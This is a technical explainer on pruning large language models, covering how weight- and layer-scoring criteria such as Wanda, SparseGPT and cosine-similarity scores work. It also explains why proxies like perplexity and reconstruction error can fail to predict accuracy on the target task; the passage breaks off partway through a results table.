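# Why language models pruned to preserve general language modelling can fail at the task they are needed for

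## How pruning works and what it tries to preserve

Pruning makes a neural network smaller or faster by deleting parts of it after training. A large language model generates text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Pruning such a model can remove single weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, or larger units up to whole layers. People prune because large models are expensive to run and often do not fit in the available memory. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral made its Ministral 3 models by pruning a parent model of 24 billion weights to 14 billion, then 8 billion, then 3 billion, with further training after each cut.

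A pruning method scores each part of a model by importance, using a rule called a criterion, and removes the lowest-scoring parts. Most criteria are designed to preserve the model's ability to predict ordinary text, or to keep its internal values close to the original ones. Users often need something narrower, such as correct arithmetic or sound answers to medical questions. A general criterion can give a low score to a part that is important for that task because the part contributes little to predicting ordinary text.

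### Why the computation survives a missing layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same internal design. Each layer, which many papers call a block, has an attention component that moves information between positions in the text and a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack in a way that makes pruning easy to follow. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

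Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, write one step of this as

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + f(x^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)})$$

where $x^{(\ell)}$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$, $\theta^{(\ell)}$ stands for the layer's weights and $f$ is the update. Over all $L$ layers the steps add up to

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f(x^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)})$$

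Deleting a layer removes its term from the sum, so $x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)}$. The next layer still receives a vector of the right length, so the model can still compute an output.

Deleting a layer can make the model perform worse because every later layer computes its update from a running total that now lacks a term. Gromov and colleagues expect this mismatch to be very damaging in general, and mild only where the total changes slowly from layer to layer, so that the input to the deleted layers is close to their output. That seems to hold across much of the depth of some models. In Llama 2 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, they could delete up to roughly half the layers before accuracy on question-answering tests collapsed.

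### What to delete, and what makes the model faster

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, regardless of their position. Width pruning removes whole neurons or attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention component), so the weight matrices lose rows and columns. Depth pruning removes entire layers. Mixture-of-experts models have many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer and send each token through only a few of them. Pruning can also remove whole experts from these models.

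Scattered zeros usually do less damage than structured cuts if no retraining follows, but they save little time on ordinary hardware. The matrix keeps its shape, and a graphics processor (GPU) takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. To skip the zeros, the software has to store the positions of the surviving weights. When half the weights are gone, those positions can take up as much space as the weights themselves, according to *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Specialised software has begun to deliver speedups. *MACKO* (Macko and Boža, 2025) reports a speedup of 1.2 to 1.5 times at 50% zeros when multiplying a matrix by a single vector, the typical case when a model serves one request at a time. Lu and colleagues' software was then faster than ordinary multiplication for batches of requests on an Nvidia H100.

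The 2:4 pattern is a compromise that keeps two of every four consecutive weights. *SpenseGPT* (2026) notes that Nvidia and AMD GPUs support it in hardware, though the rigid pattern reduces accuracy.

Removing whole layers makes a model run faster on almost any machine. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimDiff*, deleted 12 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and raised its output from 97.4 to 144.8 tokens per second. Width pruning, which narrows layers instead of removing them, is a less reliable way to speed up a model. In *Shortened LLaMA*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) pruned a 7-billion-weight model by 20% and timed it writing 128 tokens for a single request. The original took 2.4 seconds, the versions with fewer layers took 1.9, and the versions with narrower layers took 3.0 to 3.2. With one request at a time, the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and some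 of the narrowed matrices had dimensions that it processes inefficiently. However, *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports useful speedups from width pruning as well. At nearly equal amounts of arithmetic, layer removal was only slightly faster, at 80.7 milliseconds against 84.4 for width pruning.

### The procedure

Pruning starts with calibration data, a small set of texts run through the model. Kim and colleagues used ten samples from a corpus of books for *Shortened LLaMA*, and Chen and colleagues used 512 Wikipedia passages of 2,048 tokens each. A criterion that relies on general text like this is task-agnostic, while a task-aware criterion draws on data or scores from the target task, the job the user has for the model. Gromov and colleagues allow for both, with general text if the model should remain general-purpose and examples of the task if it will serve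 one purpose.

The next step is to score the layers. Some criteria use only measurements from inside the model, such as how similar a layer's output is to its input, and need just one run through the calibration texts to score every layer. Others involve deleting each layer in turn and measuring how much worse the whole model gets, which takes one run per layer. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, timed both approaches on Llama 3 8B. Deleting a quarter of the model took under nine minutes on average with the similarity score and 4.6 hours with the delete-and-measure approach.

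The scores are then used to choose which parts to delete. One-shot deletion scores every part once and removes the lowest scorers together. This can go wrong because the damage from deleting several parts is not the sum of the damage from deleting each one alone. If two layers make much the same correction, the model can work without one of them, so both get low scores, but it may fail without both. Greedy deletion guards against this by removing only the lowest scorer, rescoring the rest and repeating until the model reaches its target size. If each layer is scored by deleting it and measuring the damage, removing nine of 32 layers takes 32 measurements with one-shot deletion and 252 with greedy deletion. Trying every possible set of nine would take about 28 million.

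Greedy deletion never puts a layer back, so it can still miss the best set. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed seven layers using greedy and one-shot deletion, scoring the layers on commonsense questions. On Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, greedy deletion gave an average accuracy of 61.0%, against 55.4% for one-shot. On Llama 3.1 8B, one-shot deletion did better, with 62.5% against 61.0%.

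Retraining, also called healing or recovery, is optional, and its scale varies widely. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a pruned model for 142 minutes. Gromov and colleagues used up to 328 million tokens of web text. Mistral trained the Ministral 3 models on one to three trillion tokens, teaching each to imitate the parent's output probabilities, a technique known as distillation.

### Perplexity and benchmark accuracy

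Last, somebody has to find out how good the pruned model is, usually with two kinds of number. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. The expression inside the brackets is the average prediction loss per token. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10; perfect prediction gives 1, so lower is better. Lu and colleagues list figures for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on Wikipedia text. Unpruned, it scores 5.47. With half its weights set to zero by Wanda, a common criterion for single weights, it scores 7.79, or 11.6 if the zeros have to follow the 2:4 pattern. With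 70% of the weights gone, perplexity jumps to 214.9.

Many of these measurements use text from C4 or WikiText. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a large collection of web pages that developers often use for training, and WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of test questions that the model gets right. What counts as getting a question right differs between benchmarks, as Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, explain. On a multiple-choice test the model usually writes nothing. The evaluation software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options and takes the highest as its answer. On a generative test the model has to write out a solution, token by token, and one slip can spoil the result. Guessing also earns very different scores:

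| Benchmark | What it asks for | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answers to four-option questions on world knowledge and problem solving, across many subjects | 25% |
| ARC | Answers to multiple-choice school science questions, in an Easy and a Challenge set | about 25% |
| HellaSwag | The most plausible of four continuations of a short everyday scene | 25% |
| BoolQ | A yes or no to a question about a given passage | about 50% |
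| Winogrande | The right one of two candidates to fill a gap in a sentence, using common sense | 50% |
| GSM8K | A written, several-step solution to a school mathematics word problem | about 0% |

A pruned model that scores 27% on MMLU has therefore lost nearly all the ability the test measures, whereas one that scores 27% on GSM8K can still solve some of the problems.

### The chain of substitutions

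The user wants a model that works well in use. Nobody can measure that directly while deciding which of 32 layers to delete, so pruning methods optimise something else, often several steps removed:

- **Usefulness in deployment**: how well the model does the target task on real requests.
- **Benchmark accuracy**: how many questions it gets right on a fixed test.
- **Loss on general text**: how well it predicts C4 or WikiText, usually given as perplexity.
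- **A local measure**: a number from inside the model, such as the similarity between a layer's input and output, or the reconstruction error, which is the gap between what a part of the model computed before pruning and what it computes afterwards.

Each of these is a proxy for the one above it, which means that people optimise it instead because it is easier or takes less compute to measure. Developers sometimes say openly that they are using a proxy. Earlier work scored layers by the model's perplexity when they were removed. The Mistral team instead compared the size of the activations (the internal vectors) entering and leaving each layer, which *Ministral 3* calls a "simpler yet strong proxy" for importance.

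Computing time explains that swap, but not why so many methods use perplexity instead of accuracy, since pruning by either measure took 4.6 hours in the timings by Hinostroza and colleagues. Perplexity is attractive because it needs no labelled questions and can be used without deciding in advance what the model is for.

A good score on one of these quantities does not always carry over to the quantity above it. Selecting hard for a proxy can weaken the connection (Goodhart's law), but the connection may also be loose to begin with. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) compares ways of adjusting the surviving weights of Llama 3 8B after pruning. Fitting each matrix separately reproduced the individual matrices about as well as fitting larger pieces of the network together, but perplexity was worse, at 19.2 instead of 10.7 to 12.1. Perplexity, in turn, can be a poor guide to performance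 on a task. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of financial tasks, WikiText perplexity ranked compressed models correctly for classification but not for numerical questions, and a model pruned with Wanda kept much of its classification ability but lost most of its ability to answer numerical questions. Even a good benchmark score may not carry over to actual use. According to *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), pruned models often pick the right answer from a list but fail to produce it when asked the question directly.

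There is also evidence that the proxies track task performance. Gromov and colleagues remark that perplexity typically correlates strongly with it. In *OMP-MoE* (2026), a paper on pruning experts, reconstruction error accounts for about 95% of the variation in average accuracy across five versions of one model, from unpruned to three-quarters pruned. But those versions range so widely in how much was removed that almost any sensible measure of damage would worsen as accuracy fell.

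Someone choosing between criteria has usually already fixed the model's size, so the proxy has to separate equally small candidates, which is a much harder test. The 2026 comparison by Kim and colleagues comes closer to that test. They ranked six sets of seven models by perplexity and by accuracy, with each set pruned from the same original by the same number of layers. The two rankings were negatively correlated in five of the six sets, at worst −0.78. Seven models is a small sample, and some had almost the same perplexity, so the negative sign may not mean much. Still, low perplexity did not reliably identify the more accurate model in any of the six sets.

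## Scoring single weights by how much they change a layer's output

Deleting each of several billion weights in turn and measuring the damage isn't feasible, so criteria for single weights predict the damage instead. Most are based on a formula that Le Cun, Denker and Solla derived in *Optimal Brain Damage* at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. Their network recognized handwritten zip codes and had 2,578 adjustable parameters.

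### The second-order score

Le Cun and colleagues defined the importance of a weight as the change in the training loss when that weight becomes zero. To predict the change, they expanded the loss around the trained weights as a Taylor series. If $w$ is the list of all weights and $\delta$ a change to them, the loss $L$ changes by

$$L(w+\delta) - L(w) = \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j + O(\|\delta\|^3)$$

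The gradient $g_i$ is the slope of the loss as weight $i$ changes. The second derivatives of the loss, $h_{ij}$, form a matrix called the Hessian. Its diagonal entries $h_{ii}$, the curvatures, measure how sharply the loss bends along each weight.

Most of this expression then drops out. Training has converged, so the loss is at a minimum and every $g_i$ is zero. The cross terms go too, on the assumption that deleting several weights does as much damage as the separate deletions added together. If the loss is close to quadratic near the minimum, the higher-order terms are negligible. Deleting weight $k$ means $\delta_k = -w_k$, which leaves

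$$s_k = \frac{1}{2}\,h_{kk}\,w_k^2$$

or half the curvature times the squared weight. A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 scores 0.2, and a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 8 scores 1, so the larger weight is the one to delete.

On the zip-code network, the predicted loss matched the actual loss until about 30% of the parameters had been removed, after which the neglected terms made the prediction inaccurate. Hassibi and Stork restored the cross terms in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992) and reported that both the original formula and deletion by size alone often remove the wrong weights.

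Even in this early work, the training loss was an imperfect proxy for performance on the task. Le Cun and colleagues, guided by their scores, removed an entire layer from an earlier digit-recognition network. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, but the network misclassified fewer test digits than before. They took this as a sign that squared error was not the best objective for the task.

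### Replacing the model's loss with one matrix's output

The full Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, got around this by changing what the pruned model has to preserve. They prune one weight matrix at a time and try only to keep its output on the calibration texts close to what it was. If $W$ is the original matrix, $\widehat{W}$ the pruned one and $X$ the inputs that reach it, with one column per token, they look for the $\widehat{W}$ with enough zeros that minimises

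$$\|WX - \widehat{W}X\|^2$$

This is the layer-wise reconstruction error. "Layer" here means a single matrix, and a transformer layer contains several.

The substitution makes the mathematics much easier. The new error is exactly quadratic in the weights and is zero at the original weights, so its gradient there is zero whether or not training converged. Up to a constant factor, its Hessian is $H = XX^\top$, which depends only on the inputs and is the same for every row of the matrix. This makes it practical for SparseGPT to include the cross terms. It scores each weight by $w_m^2/[H^{-1}]_{mm}$, the error that remains after removing that weight and optimally adjusting the others in the row, and then makes that adjustment. It pruned models of about 175 billion weights in under 4.5 hours on one GPU. Frantar and Alistarh describe the method as "entirely local", and it never uses the gradient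 of the model's loss.

Wanda, from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, drops the adjustment and the cross terms. Each row of a matrix computes one output, $y = \sum_j w_j x_j$. Deleting $w_j$ changes that output by $w_j x_j$ on every token, and squaring and summing over the calibration tokens gives $w_j^2\|X_j\|^2$, where $\|X_j\|$ is the norm of the $j$-th input. Wanda's score for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is the square root of this:

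$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

The curvature of the reconstruction error along this weight is $2\|X_j\|^2$, so half the curvature times the squared weight equals the square of Wanda's score. Wanda resembles Optimal Brain Damage applied to each neuron separately, with the neuron's own output in place of the training objective. Sun and colleagues also point out this connection.

The input norm matters because language models above roughly 6 billion weights have a few internal features with values about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight that multiplies one of these features can contribute more to the output than a large weight elsewhere. Wanda compares weights only within a row and deletes the same share from each row. It needs one pass through 128 passages of C4 and no retraining. When Wanda deleted half the weights of Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell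 from 59.7% to 56.2%, the same as with SparseGPT. Deleting the smallest weights instead lowered it to 51.1%.

### Where the target task drops out

Both methods take $X$ from the calibration text, so a weight's score depends on how active its input is on that text. For example, a row might have two weights, 0.5 and 0.8, one of which must be pruned. The norms below come from equal amounts of general text and task text.

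| Weight | Input norm, general text | Score, general text | Input norm, task text | Score, task text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 12 | 9.6 |

Wanda deletes the 0.8 weight when it uses general text, but would delete the 0.5 weight if it used task text. On the task, deleting the 0.8 weight causes a squared output error of $9.6^2 \approx 92$, compared with 1 for deleting the 0.5 weight.

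A little task text among the calibration passages would not prevent this, because the squared norm is a sum over all tokens. If a share $p$ of the tokens comes from the task, the squared scores are $0.25(100 - 96p)$ and $0.64(9 + 135p)$. The second overtakes the first only when $p$ exceeds about 17%. A general web corpus is unlikely to contain that much arithmetic or clinical text. (Calibrating on task examples is the obvious response, with difficulties of its own.)

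The curvature in the original formula is an average in the same way, and so is the gradient that the derivation discards. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, repeat the derivation for language models and drop the gradient on the usual ground that training is near convergence. But convergence makes the gradient zero only for the training text as a whole. Suppose a share $p$ of that text resembles the task. At the minimum

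$$p\,g_{\text{task}} + (1-p)\,g_{\text{rest}} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_{\text{task}} = -\frac{1-p}{p}\,g_{\text{rest}}$$

With $p$ at 1%, the gradient on the task can be 99 times as large as the gradient on everything else, and the two still cancel. For small weights, the missing gradient term can outweigh the curvature term that remains. For example, deleting a weight of 0.1 with a task curvature of 1 and a task gradient of −0.2 raises the task loss by 0.005 through the curvature and by 0.02 through the gradient.

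Some evidence suggests that gradients are useful even when computed on general text. *Beyond Size* (2023) keeps the first-order term in the score and reports relative gains of up to 11.19% on coding tasks over magnitude pruning and Wanda. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradients computed over one region of the model at a time, which requires fewer computing resources than computing them through the whole network.

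Reconstruction error has no gradient to discard only because every change to the layer's output increases the error. A deletion that would improve the model's performance on the task scores as badly as one that would harm it by the same amount.

Reconstruction error also doesn't account for how later layers use the output. Two deletions that each shift a matrix's output by one unit have equal reconstruction errors, even if later layers barely use the direction of the first shift and the direction of the second decides the next token. Layer-wise pruning assumes, as *OPTIMA* (2025) states, that the final error will be small if each layer's output stays close to the original. Exact matches would guarantee this, but actual layer errors are only loosely related to the final error. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) describes later layers absorbing part of an earlier layer's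 error, while other work finds that errors build up from layer to layer. According to *Building a Nested LADDER for LLM Unstructured Post-Training Pruning* (2026), a common objective for the whole model nevertheless just adds up the separate errors.

### When a smaller error gives a worse model

*Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether reducing reconstruction error further keeps improving the model, as it should if that error is a good stand-in for the loss. The experiment used the original Llama 7B with half its weights deleted. It kept the same weights deleted and adjusted the remaining weights using 256 passages of C4. It first fitted one matrix at a time, then whole transformer layers, then took each layer's inputs from the unpruned model so that earlier errors did not accumulate, and finally fitted overlapping pairs of neighbouring layers. Together these steps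 cut the error at the end of the network by 87% to 94%.

Most of the steps helped. In a model pruned with Wanda, they lowered perplexity on WikiText from 7.25 to 6.68 and raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 54.2% to 56.2%. The last step then reduced the error on the calibration text from 0.51 to 0.38 but increased it on WikiText from 2.23 to 2.48. Perplexity rose to 6.79 and accuracy fell to 55.9%. The adjusted weights had begun to fit peculiarities of the 256 passages. With SparseGPT's choice of weights, the full sequence of steps removed 87% of the reconstruction error, yet accuracy went from 55.5% to 55.1%. These accuracy differences are small enough to be noise, but such a large reduction in error should have improved accuracy.

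This kind of overfitting did not appear in the much smaller OPT-125M. In Llama 7B, calibrating on text generated by the model itself reduced both the test error and perplexity, which supports the overfitting explanation but does not rule out that the objective is also wrong.

The clearest sign of that second problem is in *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe* (Roux, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025), which replaced Wanda's one-weight-at-a-time scoring with an optimiser that accounts for interactions between weights. The optimiser cut the error per matrix by up to 80% compared with Wanda, but when it could delete any weight, it produced consistently worse models than the simpler methods. It beat them once Roux and colleagues protected some of the weights with the highest Wanda scores from deletion, and the best consistent results came from protecting 90% of them and optimising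 over the rest. They suspect a mismatch between the local objective and the global one. It is not obvious why protecting weights by Wanda's cruder ranking helps. A thorough optimiser may find combinations of deletions whose errors cancel only on the calibration text, though that would be overfitting again.

More data should reduce overfitting but not fix a wrong objective. *The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) roughly tests this on OPT-125M with 90% of its weights deleted, using from 256 to about 32,000 passages of text. With little text, minimising reconstruction error worked better than minimising next-token loss. As the text increased, the results from minimising reconstruction error levelled off, while those from minimising next-token loss kept improving. This suggests that reconstruction error has a limit that more data doesn't remove, although the test used one small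 model at an extreme pruning ratio.

### Pruning on the model's own loss

Lee and colleagues therefore dropped the surrogate. Their method, ELSA, keeps two copies of the weights. It trains one on the next-token loss, forces the other to contain the required number of zeros, and penalizes differences between them. With 90% of Llama 2 7B's weights deleted, ELSA's perplexity on C4 was 23.1, compared with 180.9 for ALPS, the best of the layer-wise methods they tried.

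The comparison favours ELSA, which trained on 32,768 passages, while the layer-wise methods used 128. When Lee and colleagues retrained a Wanda-pruned model on the same number of passages as ELSA, it reached 34.9. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeated that comparison and got 24.3 for Wanda with full retraining and 23.2 for ELSA. At this pruning ratio, most of the improvement over plain Wanda came from training the remaining weights on the loss, and the choice of which weights to keep mattered much less. That choice mattered more at 99%, where retrained Wanda got 68.6 and ELSA got 40.0.

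ELSA offered little or no gain at moderate pruning ratios. With half the weights removed, its perplexity was 9.81, compared with 9.24 for Wanda. Under the 2:4 pattern, ELSA had a lower perplexity than SparseGPT (12.3 against 13.6) but a slightly lower average accuracy (49.6% against 50.4%).

Randrianantenaina and colleagues also bring the loss into the choice of weights, at lower cost. Their method, ETAPS, deletes weights in 32 stages and trains a small subset of the survivors after each one. The score is the size of a weight times the average absolute gradient of the loss, so the first-order term that Optimal Brain Damage discarded is now the main ingredient. ETAPS needed one GPU where ELSA used four, and 49% fewer GPU-hours. Their results for Llama 2 7B, with accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks, were:

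| Method | What it minimises | C4 perplexity, 70% deleted | Accuracy, 70% deleted | C4 perplexity, 90% deleted | Accuracy, 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | | 7.26 | 60.2% | 7.26 | 60.2% |
| Wanda | Reconstruction error | 81.5 | 35.3% | 5,099 | 32.6% |
| SparseGPT | Reconstruction error | 31.4 | 41.7% | 1,033 | 32.2% |
| ALPS | Reconstruction error | 20.2 | 45.4% | 174.5 | 32.2% |
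| ELSA | Next-token loss | 13.7 | 46.7% | 23.2 | 38.4% |
| ETAPS | Next-token loss | 10.9 | 49.2% | 17.4 | 38.8% |

The accuracy results are much less impressive than the perplexity results. At 90%, ETAPS has a perplexity 25% lower than ELSA's but an accuracy only 0.4 points higher. The Wanda model still scores 32.6%, even though its perplexity shows that it can no longer predict text at all, so that score is close to the floor for these benchmarks. ETAPS scores about six points above Wanda and 21 below the unpruned model. The benefit is clearer on the larger Llama 2 13B, where ETAPS scores 41.9% and ELSA 37.4%.

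A cheaper option is to keep pruning matrix by matrix but weight the errors by their effect on the loss. Makni, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2026), in *Two for the Price of One*, call ordinary reconstruction "gradient-blind". Their method, CACTUS, runs the calibration text through the model once in both directions and records $A$, the gradient of the loss with respect to each matrix's output. It then minimises

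$$\|A^\top(\widehat{W} - W)X\|^2$$

The objective now penalises errors in sensitive directions much more than errors in directions that hardly affect the loss. On Qwen3 4B with half the weights deleted, CACTUS reached a perplexity of 21.9 on C4, compared with 22.6 for ALPS, 24.4 for SparseGPT and 19.9 for the unpruned model. On WikiText it was barely ahead of ALPS, at 16.3 against 16.4. LLM-Surgeon, an older method, targets the same objective but did worse than ALPS on both corpora, with 23.5 on C4 and 19.8 on WikiText, and took 20 hours to run, compared with 42 minutes for CACTUS. A better objective evidently helps only if the pruner can also minimise it well.

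Other methods rely less on the loss. *MOONSHOT* (2026) combines reconstruction error with a second-order estimate of the training loss. *F-WANDA* (2026) uses squared loss gradients to decide how many weights each row keeps. It keeps Wanda's ranking within each row, since a row's gradient would multiply all its scores by the same factor. In the two-weight example, it could keep the 0.8 only if the row kept both weights.

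Nearly all of this work still uses the loss on general text. ELSA and ETAPS train on C4, and CACTUS takes its gradients from 128 C4 passages. These methods take later layers into account but still average over calibration text. A weight whose input is active mainly on task text also has little influence on the C4 loss, so a pruner that minimises that loss perfectly may still delete it.

However, the loss can come from other data. *From Local to Global* (2025) argues that a score based on the whole model's loss can be aligned with a downstream objective, and calls layer-wise reconstruction "fundamentally task-agnostic". That is a little too strong, because task text does change Wanda's ranking, as the two-weight example shows. But even on task text, reconstruction error measures how closely a matrix reproduces its old output, whether or not that output helped the model reach the right answer.

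## Scoring layers by how little they change their input

Whole layers can be scored by a simpler criterion than single weights. If the running total points in nearly the same direction before and after a layer's update, the layer seems to do little.

### The cosine score

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, measure the change with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their score for layer $\ell$, which they call Block Influence, is one minus this similarity, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the calibration text:

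$$s_\ell = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{x_t^{(\ell)} \cdot x_t^{(\ell+1)}}{\|x_t^{(\ell)}\|\,\|x_t^{(\ell+1)}\|}$$

Here $x_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that enters the layer at token $t$, and $x_t^{(\ell+1)}$ is the vector that leaves it. A layer that does not change the direction of any vector scores 0. ShortGPT scores every layer on a sample of book text and removes the lowest-scoring layers all at once.

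In the first results, removing 10 of Llama 2 13B's 40 layers lowered its MMLU accuracy only from 55.0% to 52.2%. Removing nine of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers lowered its accuracy from 45.4% to 44.0%, but its score on XSum, a summarisation benchmark, dropped from 19.4 to 0.7. Men and colleagues list such failures on generative tasks as an unexplained limitation. In a version of the 7B model with weights stored at lower precision, deleting nine layers left MMLU accuracy unchanged at about 43%, while perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8.

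Gromov and colleagues look for a run of adjacent layers instead. To delete $n$ layers, they compare the vector entering layer $\ell$ with the one entering layer $\ell+n$, for every possible starting point, and delete the run with the smallest angle between the two:

$$d(\ell, n) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_T^{(\ell)} \cdot x_T^{(\ell+n)}}{\|x_T^{(\ell)}\|\,\|x_T^{(\ell+n)}\|}\right)$$

They use only the last token of each text, since its vector is the only one that depends on the whole text, and average over many texts. They don't expect the choice between angle and cosine to matter much. They could remove about 20% of the layers in Qwen models, about 35% in Mistral 7B and 45% to 55% in Llama 2 before MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

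They also tried simply deleting the deepest layers except the last, which requires no measurements. Without retraining, this did much worse on Llama 2 70B than choosing layers by angle, so the angles contain useful information. After some retraining, the two methods gave similar results.

The main advantage of these scores is that they take little compute. Running a text through the model once produces the input and output of every layer, so pruning Llama 3 8B this way took minutes instead of hours.

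The scores also change little as pruning proceeds. Deleting a layer cannot affect the scores of earlier layers, because the model computes their inputs and outputs first. Hinostroza and colleagues found that deleting a layer in Mistral 7B slightly raised the scores of some later layers, so greedy and one-shot deletion gave nearly the same result. But a layer's importance can change even when its score does not. On mathematics problems, Mistral's layer 17 was moderately important at first and became much more important once some later layers were gone, a change its cosine score could not reflect.

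### Why deep layers score low

In most models, the deeper layers score lowest, apart from the last one. This is partly due to the transformer's design. In nearly all current models, each component rescales its input vector to a standard size before computing an update, but adds the update to the unscaled vector. Men and colleagues show that in a randomly initialised model, the length of this vector grows roughly with the square root of the depth, while the updates stay about the same size. Later updates therefore turn the vector less.

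For example, suppose the total has length $\sqrt{\ell}$ when it enters layer $\ell$, and the layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity is then $\sqrt{\ell/(\ell+1)}$, so the score is 0.106 at layer 4 and 0.016 at layer 30, although both layers add updates of the same length.

Men et al. take this as a reason to expect deep layers to be redundant. The argument has some merit, because a layer that rescales its input responds to relative changes, which cosine similarity measures. But the calculation applies to an untrained model, so a deep layer's low score is partly a result of its position.

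Deleting the last layer of Llama 2 7B raised perplexity on book text from 7.6 to 13.4, even though the argument implies that this layer should be the most expendable. Nearly all the damage came from losing its feed-forward network, since deleting only that raised perplexity to 12.4 and deleting only the attention component raised it to 7.7. Men and colleagues suggest that this network effectively belongs to the final step, which turns the vector into token probabilities.

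Cosine similarity also ignores vector length. A layer that doubled every vector without changing its direction would score 0, even though later updates would make up a smaller part of the total. In *SimDiff*, Chen and colleagues therefore combine the cosine score with the average size of the change, on the hypothesis that important layers make large changes.

The size of a change alone seems to be a poor guide to which layers can be removed. *ReplaceMe* (2025) reports an experiment that deleted each possible run of eight adjacent layers from a model and compared its activations before and after. The model was more accurate after losing runs with a smaller cosine distance, but less accurate after losing runs with a smaller straight-line distance. This is probably because the vectors are longer in deep layers, so straight-line differences are larger there even when they matter less.

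### A low score with a large effect

A small change in direction can still determine the model's answer. Suppose the vector (10, 0) enters a layer that adds (0, 0.5). The output is (10, 0.5), the cosine similarity is 0.9988 and the score is 0.0012, so this layer would be among the first removed. But if a later layer uses only the second coordinate, it receives 0.5 with the first layer and 0 without it.

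Hinostroza and colleagues prove that the damage can be total. Take any set of labelled examples with no two inputs alike, and any positive score $\varepsilon$, however small. Then there is a transformer with these properties:

- It labels every example correctly.
- One of its layers scores $\varepsilon$, and all the others score higher.
- Without that layer, it labels every example wrongly.

(If the number of classes is odd, their construction still gets one class right and needs a small adjustment.)

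The proof relies on two conditions. A later layer has to amplify the small change, and the other layers have to make large changes in dimensions that are irrelevant to the answer, which gives them high scores. The simplest version has three layers and vectors with three coordinates. At the end, the model answers A if the first coordinate is larger than the second, and B if it is smaller. The third coordinate has no effect on the answer. The correct answer is always A. With 1 as the small constant in the proof and 20 as the large one, the computation is:

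| Step | Change | Vector | Score | Vector if layer 2 is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 1, 0) | | (0, 1, 0) |
| Layer 1 | Adds 20 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 20) | 0.950 | (0, 1, 20) |
| Layer 2 | Adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 20) | 0.0012 | |
| Layer 3 | Adds 20 times the first coordinate to itself and subtracts 20 from the third | (21, 1, 0) | 0.948 | (0, 1, 0) |

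The full model answers A. Without layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to amplify, so the model answers B. Layer 1 has the highest score of the three, but deleting it would not change the answer.

In the theorem, the model is tested on the same examples used for calibration, so a model can fail in this way even if the user calibrates on the target task.

The theorem shows that no cosine score, however low, guarantees by itself that a layer is safe to delete. But because it is an existence proof, it doesn't show whether training produces models in which deleting a low-scoring layer does harm, or how often. The general construction is also far from a normal language model, since it treats each example as a single token, stores the label in that token's initial vector and switches attention off.

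Hinostroza and colleagues believe both conditions can arise in trained models, since much of what a model computes may be irrelevant to any one task. The few extremely large internal features of big language models could plausibly contribute to the second condition, because they can dominate the angle between two vectors so that changes in other features barely affect it.

### How well the score tracks accuracy

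To test the score, Hinostroza and colleagues deleted each of the 28 middle layers in turn from three trained models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo. They recorded the change in accuracy on ten datasets, which included mathematics, code, commonsense questions and general web text. If the score worked well, deleting layers with higher scores would cause larger drops in accuracy, and the correlation between score and accuracy change would be close to −1.

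| Model | Correlation | Share of the variation that the score accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | −0.46 | 21% |
| Mistral | −0.23 | 5% |
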